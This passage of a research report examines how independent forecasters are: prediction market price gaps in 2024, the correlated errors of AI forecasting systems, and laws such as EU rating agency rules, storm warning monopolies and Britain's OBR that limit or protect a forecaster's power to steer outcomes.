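In a well-connected market, two prices for the same thing can't differ for long. On the day before the election, according to Blockworks' *Crypto prediction markets favor Trump in tight race with Harris*, Polymarket had Trump at 58% and Harris at 42%, while PredictIt had them level. Someone who bought Harris on Polymarket for 42 cents and Trump on PredictIt for about 50 would have paid 92 cents for a near-certain dollar. Enough of these trades would have closed the gap, but PredictIt's $850 limit meant one person could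 buy only 1,700 contracts there and make about $136 before fees.

The law separated other platforms by barring Americans from Betfair, a British betting exchange, and from Polymarket. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) found an average gap of 6.2 percentage points between nine platforms' odds on the same election. Clinton and Huang found that opportunities for risk-free profit peaked in the last two weeks, when information was most plentiful and prices should have been converging.

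Clinton told DL News that this was the paper's real point, and that people had made too much of the accuracy figures. Daily price changes on different platforms were largely unrelated, even for the same contract. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, price movements tended to reverse the next day. He concludes that traders were often reacting to each other rather than to political news.

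If so, the platforms were independent in a way that doesn't help the public much. Forecasters can correct each other when they have different information, but differences in noise mostly confuse people. Averaging the platforms' prices would still cancel some of the noise, if people saw both.

A six-point gap may also matter less for steering than it seems. In the choice between A and B, for example, forecasts of 52% and 58% would lead to the same outcome. Kalshi's odds on Trump ranged from 49% to 58% during its month of trading, so it and Polymarket nearly always had the same favourite. PredictIt showed a level race, and that kind of disagreement could leave people without a common cue.

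### Which platform the others followed

Aktuğ and Torul used a method from research on stock exchanges to work out which platform led. When prices on several platforms track the same event, some price movements are temporary, while others last and spread. A platform's information share is its contribution to the lasting movements. The table gives Aktuğ and Torul's central estimates of these shares for 2024.

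| Period | Polymarket | Betfair | Kalshi | Highest bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November | 48% | 37% | Left out | 11% |
| Week around the Biden–Trump debate in June | 3% | 24% | Not yet open | 32% |
| Two weeks around Biden's withdrawal in July | 37% | 41% | Not yet open | 20% |
| 4 October to 5 November | 44% | 6% | 41% | 5% |

Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill led from May to July, while Polymarket contributed 5% to 10%. By the autumn, Polymarket led. The leader also depended on how often Aktuğ and Torul compared prices, with Polymarket leading at five-minute intervals and Betfair at hourly ones.

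All of these numbers are very uncertain. In one version of the full-year estimate, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's share ran from 2% to 84%. Its estimated share was only about 15% in the week around election day, which is hard to reconcile with 44% for the month before. Still, *Price discovery and trading in modern prediction markets* (Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou, 2026), which compared Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the trading app Robinhood, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), that study found that Polymarket's prices predicted Kalshi's later prices but not the reverse, although gaps between the two persisted.

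This can be true alongside Clinton and Huang's finding that daily price changes were largely unrelated, because an information share divides up the lasting price movement the platforms have in common but doesn't measure how much there is. The platforms didn't move together on most days, but Polymarket may have led the others when they did.

Kalshi's 41% within about a month of opening is encouraging for supporters of competition. If the estimate is roughly right, an established forecaster's lead gives it little protection once a rival can legally enter. But the estimate's confidence interval ran from 1% to 42%, and Kalshi was unusual in opening the market to Americans who had been legally barred from the larger exchanges.

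### Did one number become the focal point?

Leading other markets isn't the same as leading the public, because voters and donors are more likely to remember the number that journalists repeat than to calculate information shares. Nechepurenko argues that this number was Polymarket's and that it served as a focal point for donors, party officials and the media. His paper, which he wrote alone for a company in Dubai, is more useful as an interpretation of other people's results than as evidence.

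Nechepurenko suggests that a price movement is more likely to coordinate people when it lasts, when traders mostly agree on its direction, and when it doesn't come from a few large accounts. He applies this to data from Tsang and Yang's *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2026), which examines individual trades on Polymarket after three events. After the June debate, Trump's price jumped by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of the gain remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by about as much and stayed there. Biden's withdrawal moved it by less than 4 cents, with heavy trading in both directions. Nechepurenko therefore scores the assassination attempt as a strong signal and the other two as weak. The scores are rough, because he had no direct figures on how concentrated the trading was and judged the level of agreement from descriptions.

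The contest between Trump and Harris is also a poor example of a coordination problem, since most voters wanted one of them to win whatever other people did. Biden's decision to withdraw is a better one. A Democratic donor or politician who called for him to go would gain influence if many others did the same, but could suffer for it if he stayed. Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to roughly 50% the next day. Nervous Democrats who saw that rise could have concluded that others shared their doubts.

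But they had also watched the debate, read the polls and spoken to each other. Nechepurenko accepts that nobody can yet separate the effect of the market price from these influences, and that the size of its effect "remains an open empirical question". He also reports earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated. In October 2016, leading forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of becoming president, and she lost. We can't tell from the data whether the forecasts were simply wrong or made her supporters complacent.

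Nechepurenko thinks Polymarket had the most influence on public debate from June to August, when a small order could still move its price a long way. Aktuğ and Torul find that it contributed little to the lasting movements in the odds during the first part of that period. If both are right, Polymarket's price became the one to quote before it became the one that other markets followed. A forecaster could then become focal through novelty and visibility, even when it has more established rivals. However, Nechepurenko relies on indirect signs of how often the media cited Polymarket, and nobody has tested whether people acted on its price more than on other markets' prices.

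### Readers who take sides

Rival coalitions would form more easily if people chose forecasters for the outcomes they predict. In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, Madson and Hillygus (2020) report two survey experiments in which participants considered a poll more credible when the majority in it agreed with them. This makes it plausible that supporters of a trailing candidate would prefer a forecaster who is more favorable to their side. For coalitions to form this way, people would also have to seek out the favorable forecast, ignore the others and act differently because of it.

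The market studies don't show whether this happened in 2024, because they recorded trades and prices but not who read them. In Sherwood News' *The money is flooding in*, a Kalshi representative responded to accusations that Trump's supporters were raising his odds to sway public opinion. He said the exchange's larger traders leaned towards Harris and Trump's gains came from smaller bettors. That makes a plot by a few rich traders less likely on Kalshi, but it doesn't rule out thousands of small bettors backing the candidate they hoped would win. The figures also come from Kalshi itself, which has an interest in the answer.

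The congressional elections in November 2026 will be a better chance to study readers. Kalshi has agreed to supply its odds to the television networks CNN and CNBC from 2026, and that exposure alone could make its number focal, whatever its record. Researchers could look for races where Kalshi and Polymarket disagree about the favourite and ask whether donors who watch those networks behave differently from donors who follow Polymarket. They would need to allow for other differences between the two audiences, perhaps by comparing how each group's donations change when a gap opens. Both groups would face the same candidates with the same real prospects, so a difference that appeared only when the odds diverged would be evidence of steering.

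## Measurements of AI forecasters: how independent several systems are

Some of the traders on Kalshi and Polymarket are now AI systems, and the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans. A society with five popular systems from five companies may still lack forecaster plurality, because the systems may share training text, underlying models and news sources, and therefore give nearly the same forecasts.

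### How accurate the best systems are

In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. AIs also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, with humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen accepts that AI is now close to top humans but considers recent tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

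Metaculus also runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the humans won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The other main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

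Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are competing with old predictions, which the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different doubt because, on market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, Cassi scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters 75.6. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters saw the price too, so this doesn't refute the claim of parity,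 but it makes both scores less impressive.

Start-ups also point to their trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats profits like these as what we should expect when AI overtakes human forecasters. The profits are impressive, but people who lost money are less likely to talk about it.

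### Who relies on them

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a co-founder of Preseen saying that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. The start-up Mantic has customers who trade on its forecasts, and has also worked for the British government and a large American company. These are the founders' own accounts, and they don't include figures for how many people act on the same forecast.

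General chatbots could matter more than specialised forecasting systems, because far more people have access to them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems. It is unknown how many people ask chatbots for forecasts and then act on the answers.

A forecast that a hedge fund buys and keeps private can't be a focal point. A chatbot's answer to one user can be one only if users assume that everyone else is getting the same answer, which becomes more reasonable to assume as the systems become more alike.

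### What correlated forecasters are worth

One way to measure how alike AI forecasters are is the correlation between their errors. The correlation between two forecasters is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors rise and fall together exactly.

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, the variance of each one's error is v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. If we average the forecasts, the variance of the error is

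v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Averaging m fully independent forecasters would give v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent ones the group is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five forecasters with an error correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

| Forecasters | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
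| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The equivalent number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand companies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent forecasters, so reducing the correlation would help much more than adding companies.

### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured this correlation for the language models GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google). Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question and some background, with no news search. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

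The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. The average was 0.77. Some models may have seen the answers in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The average was then 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise, equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. But the formula above gives 1.18 for three models, and 1.3 is the ceiling for an unlimited number of models with this correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. The effective number of forecasters doesn't account for this shared bias, and averaging the models would leave a bias of about 11 points.

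However, this way of measuring errors makes any group of forecasters look alike. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters typically miss this by 20 points, in unrelated directions. When an event happens, both forecasts were probably too low, and when it doesn't, both were probably too high. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though their mistakes about the probability were independent.

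We can roughly correct for bad luck that any forecaster would have shared. The Metaculus community's forecasts on the same questions had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If nobody could have done better than the community, shared bad luck accounts for about half of the variance in the models' errors. Removing it leaves a correlation of about 0.5, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. The community surely made some avoidable mistakes, so the true number is probably between 1.2 and 1.5.

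Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. A comparison with individual Metaculus users on the same questions, using the same definition of error, would be more convincing. The three models are also old by late-2026 standards and lacked the search tools that the best systems now use. Newer systems might differ more if they find different evidence, or less if they all find the same articles.

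### Whether people have absorbed the models' errors

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasts. For 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the community's forecast from before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After he allowed for that, the models' apparent influence was small and could easily have been due to chance.

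Spiro then compared the topics on which humans and models were biased. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the resemblance disappeared. Spiro interprets this to mean that the models had learned human biases from their training text. But with only five topics, chance could easily have produced the change.

Spiro describes the monoculture as "built but not yet activated", but the evidence for "not yet activated" is weak. His test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. He also generated the models' forecasts in 2025, using models more advanced than any that Metaculus users could have consulted in early 2023, so he could have missed an early influence. The study also provides little evidence about the general public, because Metaculus users are unusually skilled and therefore less likely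 than most people to defer to a chatbot.

### How much agreement is too much

Concern about monoculture predates AI forecasters. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of many decision makers relying on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, sharing a method can look best to each decision maker yet leave society worse off than independent evaluators would, even noisier ones. For example, if two employers use the same screening software and it underrates an applicant, the applicant misses out on both jobs.

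Language models from different companies seem to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies. If that also holds for forecasting, competition to be the most accurate could make forecasters less independent, which would weaken the case for having several.

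Shared errors also make AI systems bad at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI auditor might likewise approve a forecaster's errors when it shares them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Raghavan has since questioned this kind of measurement himself in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which reanalysed similar data with an allowance for how hard each question was. Two models that both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will agree often, even if they are unrelated. With this allowance, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

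But a second experiment suggested the opposite. Jo and colleagues had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the method attributed any mistake they all made to the question being hard. The correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. If every available model had the same blind spot, this method could not detect it. Jo and colleagues say they can't yet tell which explanation is correct for the models they studied.

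The choice of baseline is a serious problem for anyone counting independent forecasters. Several AI systems look like one when measured against a simple baseline, but may look independent against a generous one because the comparison includes nothing sufficiently different from them. Including human forecasters would help only if they don't share the models' biases, and Spiro thinks they did share them before ChatGPT.

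### Many voices, one source

Forecasters who think for themselves can still agree because they share sources. On the night of the US presidential election in November 2000, the rival television networks ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC all relied on Voter News Service, a consortium they owned with the Associated Press, for exit polls and vote counts.

Around 8 p.m. Eastern time the networks projected that Al Gore would win Florida, and about two hours later they withdrew the projection. Shortly after 2 a.m. all five projected, within a few minutes of each other, that George W. Bush had won Florida and with it the presidency. Gore phoned Bush to concede, then retracted his concession as Bush's lead shrank. By about 4 a.m. the networks had withdrawn their projection for Bush too.

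The networks had their own analysts and strong reasons to embarrass one another, but this didn't protect viewers from errors in the data they shared. They could also watch each other's broadcasts, so the second mistaken call was probably partly due to copying. The Associated Press, which ran its own vote count, never made that call. One independent source of data was more useful that night than several more interpretations of the shared data.

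For AI forecasters, market prices could become a similar common source. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench correlated above 0.95 with the market price. One leading anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time. Dominus warns that this resemblance doesn't show how a system arrived at its forecasts, partly because outside developers don't publish what their systems were shown. But if several systems rely on one market, a trader who moves its price could move all their forecasts.

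Preseen's co-founder expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If that happens, the prices that AI forecasters consult would be set largely by other AI forecasters, and an early error could last a long time before anyone with separate information corrected it.

### What independence would cost

Giving forecasters different data is probably the most practical way to make them more independent, since it can also make them more accurate. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, while Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records to decide which pundits to use. Each company has a commercial reason to find data its rivals don't use. But many of the best systems combine language models from several large companies. Five start-ups that combine the same models may inherit the same errors, even though their brands and research methods are separate.

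Hiding market prices from the systems would remove one common source, but it would also make their forecasts much less accurate. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price. Their typical score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Models with good research tools would presumably lose less accuracy, but they could also look up the price themselves.

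Developers could instead train models to make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, which studies the limits of this approach, describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. On those tasks, developers can get some independence without losing accuracy. This gets harder as models improve, because two models that are almost always right can disagree on few cases.

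Making forecasters' errors less correlated can be worth some loss of individual accuracy. Five forecasters with an error correlation of 0.8 have an average whose error variance is 84% of a single forecaster's. If their correlation were 0.3, the figure would be 44%, so each forecaster's error variance could almost double before the average became worse than it was at 0.8. But this benefits only people who combine the forecasts. Someone who relies on a single forecaster gets less accuracy, and a company that made its system less accurate to help the average would lose customers.

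Rewarding forecasters for being different as well as accurate could change that incentive. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Raghavan in which players rewarded this way may do better with a noisier model, or one their competitors don't use, than with the most accurate model.

Adding more forecasters doesn't guarantee a better average. In the Metaculus contest, the top ten bots together scored almost as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points per question. The weaker bots made many more mistakes, though their mistakes may well have been different from those of the top ten.

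### Agreeing on a choice

All of these studies measure whether systems' errors are correlated. In the choice between standards A and B, forecasts of "10%" and "90%" would both come true, so five systems that all published "90%" would have no errors to correlate. The effective number would not measure their steering power. To measure that, we need to know how often the systems would choose the same forecast when several different forecasts would come true.

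The two kinds of correlation could differ a great deal. Systems trained on the same text might make the same mistakes about the economy but choose differently between A and B because of details of their software. Or systems with unrelated errors might always choose the same standard because their developers all told them to favour the status quo. In the second case, five accurate forecasters that never communicated could steer outcomes as a single forecaster would, much as colluding firms recovered a monopolist's power in the market models.

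The bias Spiro found suggests one way this could happen. If models tend to overestimate the probability of "yes", they might all favour A when asked "Will A become the standard?" and all favour B when asked the same question about B. Whoever worded the question would then have the power to steer the outcome, perhaps without realising it. This is speculation, because Spiro's questions had already been resolved, so the models' forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes.

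The systems may also fail to notice that they have a choice between two self-consistent forecasts. To find both, a system has to predict what would happen if it published each number, which is a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them weaker than top superforecasters. A system that is excellent at ordinary questions could therefore choose a winner while its developer believed it was only predicting one.

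Researchers could test for a correlated choice with fairly little effort. They could describe a population in which either of two forecasts would come true if it were made, ask several systems for a single forecast, and repeat the question with the names and the wording reversed. If each of five systems were equally likely to pick either outcome and chose independently, all five would agree one time in 16. The outcomes should be equally good for everyone, because if one were better, the systems might all choose it for that reason.

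## The legal record: rules that limit or protect forecasting authority

No law yet appears to regulate forecasting authority in general, meaning one forecaster's power to choose between outcomes. Legislators have instead regulated particular kinds of forecast, such as credit ratings, storm warnings, opinion polls and budget forecasts. Some of these rules limit a forecaster's authority and others protect it. For example, the European Union wants borrowers to use more rating agencies, while Japan and South Africa restrict who may warn the public about a storm.

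### Spreading ratings among more agencies

The most direct attempt to spread forecasting authority is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013), which amended the EU's rules for rating agencies during the euro debt crisis. Under Article 8d, a borrower that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider hiring at least one with no more than 10% of the market. The borrower can decide against this as long as it records the decision.

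The rule has changed market shares very little. Keogh, reporting on the first official figures, put Moody's and S&P together at more than 70% of revenue in 2012 and Fitch at almost 18%, leaving roughly 12% at most for everyone else. The latest *CRA Market Share Report* (2025), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, lists S&P at 50.4% of 2024 revenue, Moody's at 29.6% and Fitch at 11.8%. Sixteen smaller agencies and groups shared the remaining 8.1%, down from 9.7% in the previous edition.

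ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) found that only 570 of 31,518 bonds and similar instruments with at least two ratings had one from a small agency. ESMA couldn't tell whether the 4,169 borrowers had truly considered a small agency, because that would have required inspecting their records, which is the job of national authorities. After Brexit, Britain kept the rule that borrowers must consider one, and the Financial Conduct Authority is still studying whether it works, according to its *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

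A stricter rule would probably spread the ratings business more widely. In ESMA's simulations, stronger requirements to use small agencies for additional ratings cut industry concentration by roughly 40% to 55% on average. But the borrower would still choose and pay the agency, so new agencies would have the same reason to be lenient that Becker and Milbourn suspected when Fitch grew.

The regulation is stricter for complex products. A borrower that wants a rating for a structured finance product, which pools loans and sells claims on them, must hire at least two agencies, and neither may own shares in the other. For re-securitisations, which bundle claims on other structured products, an agency can rate new products backed by one lender's assets for only four years. It then may not rate them for as long as its contract lasted, up to four years. Small agencies are exempt. The four-year rule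 works like a term limit, and an agency that expects a successor to examine the same lender has more reason to be careful. The European Parliament and Council kept the rule narrow partly because frequent changes of agency would raise costs and could harm the quality and continuity of ratings.

They also barred anyone with at least 5% of one agency from holding 5% of another, except through certain diversified funds. Unlike a count of agencies, this rule guards against the kind of collusion that restored a monopolist's power in the market models. Another provision created a public website where investors can compare ratings of the same borrower. The website should limit confusion if the sunspot experiments are a guide, because groups given two conflicting hints coordinated well when everyone could see both.

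One of the EU's safeguards might conflict with Manso's remedy, a small fee that an agency earns for as long as the borrower survives. Under the regulation, an agency's fees should not depend on the outcome of its work. This rule is meant to stop borrowers from buying good ratings, but a regulator could easily read it as forbidding Manso's fee too.

### Removing the duty to rely on a rating

Some investors have to follow a rating agency's ratings. In the earlier example from Boot and Milbourn's model, an agency whose ratings bind 60% of investors can keep a firm safe by itself. If a reform frees half of those investors, the agency can no longer do this unless enough other investors choose to follow it.

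The United States tried this kind of reform in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. The section required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules with their own standard of creditworthiness. Regulators rewrote their rules on bank capital and money market funds, among others. But insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who went on using ratings, and private investors can still write ratings into their contracts. Regulators may also replace one forecaster with another. American bank regulators, for example, adopted risk scores for loans to foreign governments from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

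The EU set a similar goal. Banks, insurers and funds must make their own assessment of credit risk and may not rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The European Commission was to work towards deleting all references to ratings for regulatory purposes from EU law by 2020, if it found suitable alternatives. In 2021, ESMA still described ratings as inputs to the formulas that determine how much capital firms need.

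The regulation's preamble calls ratings "not mere opinions", because regulated investors use them to comply with the law. Yet each agency must state that its rating is an opinion and that people should rely on it only to a limited degree. Both descriptions are fair, because a forecast can be uncertain and still have a large effect. But the warning probably does little to reduce steering, since the students in the sunspot experiment followed a hint they knew was irrelevant.

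Removing the requirement to follow ratings has a drawback when the agency uses its influence well. In Boot and Milbourn's model, pessimistic lenders may push a good firm into the risky project if nobody has to follow the rating. Removing the requirement therefore makes most sense where the agency often picks the worse outcome, or where people would coordinate well without it.

### Fixing the moment of publication

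A forecaster can also steer outcomes by choosing when to publish. A downgrade in the middle of a bond sale may do more damage than the same downgrade a month later. EU law removes much of this choice for ratings of governments. Under ESMA's *Article 8a sovereign ratings*, an agency must publish a calendar of rating dates each December for the following year. The dates must be Fridays, with no more than three for a government that didn't ask for a rating. An agency can depart from the calendar only when its other legal duties require it, and must then explain why.

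ESMA (2023) advises rating agencies to publish on a Friday after EU markets have closed, so that ratings don't disrupt trading. Investors then have the weekend to read the agency's reasons. Scope Ratings (2025), a German agency, published its 2026 calendars under the EU rules and similar British ones. Both also require it to review each government's rating at least every six months.

European stock markets reacted less to S&P's bad news about governments after the EU's new rules took effect. The fixed calendar for publishing ratings may not be the reason, because the rules also changed many other things and the debt crisis was easing. A fixed date could even make a rating more of a focal point, because everyone knows when to look for it.

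The same regulation limits how openly an agency can bargain with governments. An agency may explain that pension costs lowered a country's rating, but it may not tell the government to cut pensions. It also can't announce a revision for a group of countries without a report on each, because lawmakers feared that alarm about one country would spread to the others. These rules come closer than most to addressing steering, although a finance minister can usually work out which policies the agency would favour.

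Some countries' election laws simply ban the publication of new polls shortly before a vote. Italy does so for the last 15 days of a campaign, and France on election day and the day before. These bans stop every pollster from influencing late voters, however many there are. But parties and rich donors can still commission private polls, so the bans keep information from the voters who most depend on public sources.

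### Reserving storm warnings for one voice

Storm warnings can change who drowns and which roads fill with traffic, so several countries protect a single source for them. Under Japan's Meteorological Service Act, a company needs permission from the Japan Meteorological Agency to run a forecasting business, and the agency largely reserves the right to issue warnings for itself. In 2013, South Africa made it an offence, punishable by a fine or prison, to publish a severe-weather warning without written permission from the national weather service.

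The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, thinks the national weather service should normally be the authoritative voice for warnings. Its main argument is that people who hear conflicting warnings may delay while they look for confirmation. This is plausible for evacuations, where people have no safe middle choice like 50 in the sunspot game. Without an exclusive right to issue warnings, a lone alarmist could also cause a needless evacuation, much as the harsher rating agency can prevail in Manso's model.

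When only the state service may issue warnings, nobody else can correct a missed one in time. To warn the public of a flood that the service has overlooked, a private forecaster must get permission, persuade the service or break the law. It is also hard to tell from death tolls whether this restriction saves lives, because countries differ in their storms, buildings and quality of weather services.

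Japan's division of labour seems the better model for performative forecasts. Many licensed companies can forecast, while one public body decides when to issue a warning. This resembles the earlier suggestion that forecasters report every self-consistent forecast and leave the announcement to a body with a mandate. South Africa's law divides the work similarly, but its threat of prison could discourage forecasters from publishing useful information that falls just short of a warning.

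### A budget forecaster with a mandate

Parliament gave the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) an authority that private forecasters lack. The OBR's task is to forecast the British economy and public finances, and to judge whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal rules, which are limits the government sets on its own borrowing and debt. Other institutes publish rival forecasts, but the official judgement depends only on the OBR's.

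The fiscal rules give the OBR more steering power than its reputation alone would. In October 2024 it forecast that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, would meet her main rule, to cover day-to-day spending from revenue by 2029–30, with £9.9 billion to spare. By March 2025, its forecast before any new measures showed a shortfall of £4.1 billion. Reeves announced cuts, notably to sickness and disability benefits, and the published forecast again had £9.9 billion to spare. The forecast of a shortfall was self-defeating because she acted on it. The OBR and the Treasury go through several rounds of this before each budget to reach a self-consistent forecast, one that allows for the policies it has prompted.

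In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, which took about £16 billion off the revenue it expected in 2029–30. Higher forecasts for wages and prices offset much of the loss, but the productivity revision alone, on which good economists could disagree, exceeded the chancellor's whole margin for meeting her fiscal rules. She then more than doubled that margin, to about £22 billion, and decided that the OBR should assess whether the rules are being met only once a year. Both changes reduce the OBR's power to steer outcomes without changing the accuracy of its forecasts or creating a competing forecaster.

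Critics in 2025 and early 2026, including trade union leaders and some Labour politicians, argued that unelected forecasters had too much influence over tax and welfare. The OBR's defenders recalled September 2022, when Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast and government borrowing costs jumped. The critics' complaint seems better aimed at the fiscal rules, because if the government abolished the OBR but kept the rules, someone else would have to make the forecast. Before 2010 the Treasury made it, and the Treasury had an obvious interest in the result.

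By law, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must base its forecasts on the government's stated policies and may not consider the effects of alternatives. This keeps it out of politics, but it also prevents the OBR from telling Parliament which other combinations of policy and forecast would have been consistent. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after the OBR accidentally made its budget forecast accessible before the chancellor's speech. A publishing mistake like this is much easier to identify than a questionable choice between defensible forecasts.

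### Antitrust and trust earned by accuracy

A forecaster who gains a monopoly by being accurate does not break antitrust law by doing so. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolisation from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". If the public settled on one forecaster because of a small early lead, that would be a historic accident in this sense. EU law likewise prohibits the abuse of a dominant position but not dominance itself.

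Antitrust authorities can act against a forecaster that gains or keeps its position by buying rivals, denying them data or paying phone makers to install only its chatbot. In 2024 an American court found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine. The court's 2025 remedy barred exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini AI app as well as for search. Rules like this help keep a leading AI forecaster open to competition, but they do not govern which self-consistent forecast it publishes.

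Regulators would also have trouble measuring a forecaster's share of the market. *Market or Markets?* (2024) describes the boundaries of search markets as a central dispute in the cases against Google, and examines how people search in 30 subject areas. In 24 of them, participants began with a Google product more than half of the time. Only 13.9% of sessions included a move between a Google product and another company's specialised search engine. A single overall share would hide the power of a forecaster that dominated election forecasts but was hardly ever consulted about house prices.

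How large a credit rating agency appears depends on the measure used. Scope has 1.2% of the revenue in ESMA's figures, but it rates 33% of non-financial companies' instruments and 40% of those from governments and public bodies. S&P has half of the revenue and rates 67% and 58% of the same two groups. The coverage percentages overlap because several agencies can rate the same bond, and they include unsolicited ratings. Neither revenue nor coverage shows which agencies' ratings investors act on.

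German broadcasting law comes closest to a legal measure of market share in belief. Under it, regulators presume that a television company has dominant power over opinion once its channels reach 30% of viewing. This test works because researchers can measure viewing. Belief is harder to measure, since some people read a forecast without trusting it, while others never read it but copy those who do.

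### Performative power as the measure

Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power partly to avoid these problems. An investigator estimates how much people's behaviour changes when the firm changes its predictions, without first deciding who its competitors are. An overlooked rival still affects the estimate, because people who can turn elsewhere respond less. The usual alternatives fit poorly. The gap between price and cost means little when a service is free, and the number of users counts an abandoned account the same as a daily reader.

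Search advertising gives an example of how to estimate the power to steer outcomes. An advertisement in the first slot beside search results got 0.0048 more clicks per view than the roughly 0.023 it would have got in the second. The search company could therefore raise the advertisement's clicks by 21% by moving it up one place. The company's power is at least this large, because it could also do other things.

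Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the idea to the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own price-comparison service over rivals in its search results. Experiments suggest that consistently demoting a site from the top position can cut its clicks there by as much as 66%. Suppose that 80% of a rival's traffic comes from Google, and that 70% of this arrives while the rival is in one of the top two positions. If the average effect over the two positions is a fifth smaller than at the top, the share of the rival's traffic that Google can influence is

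0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

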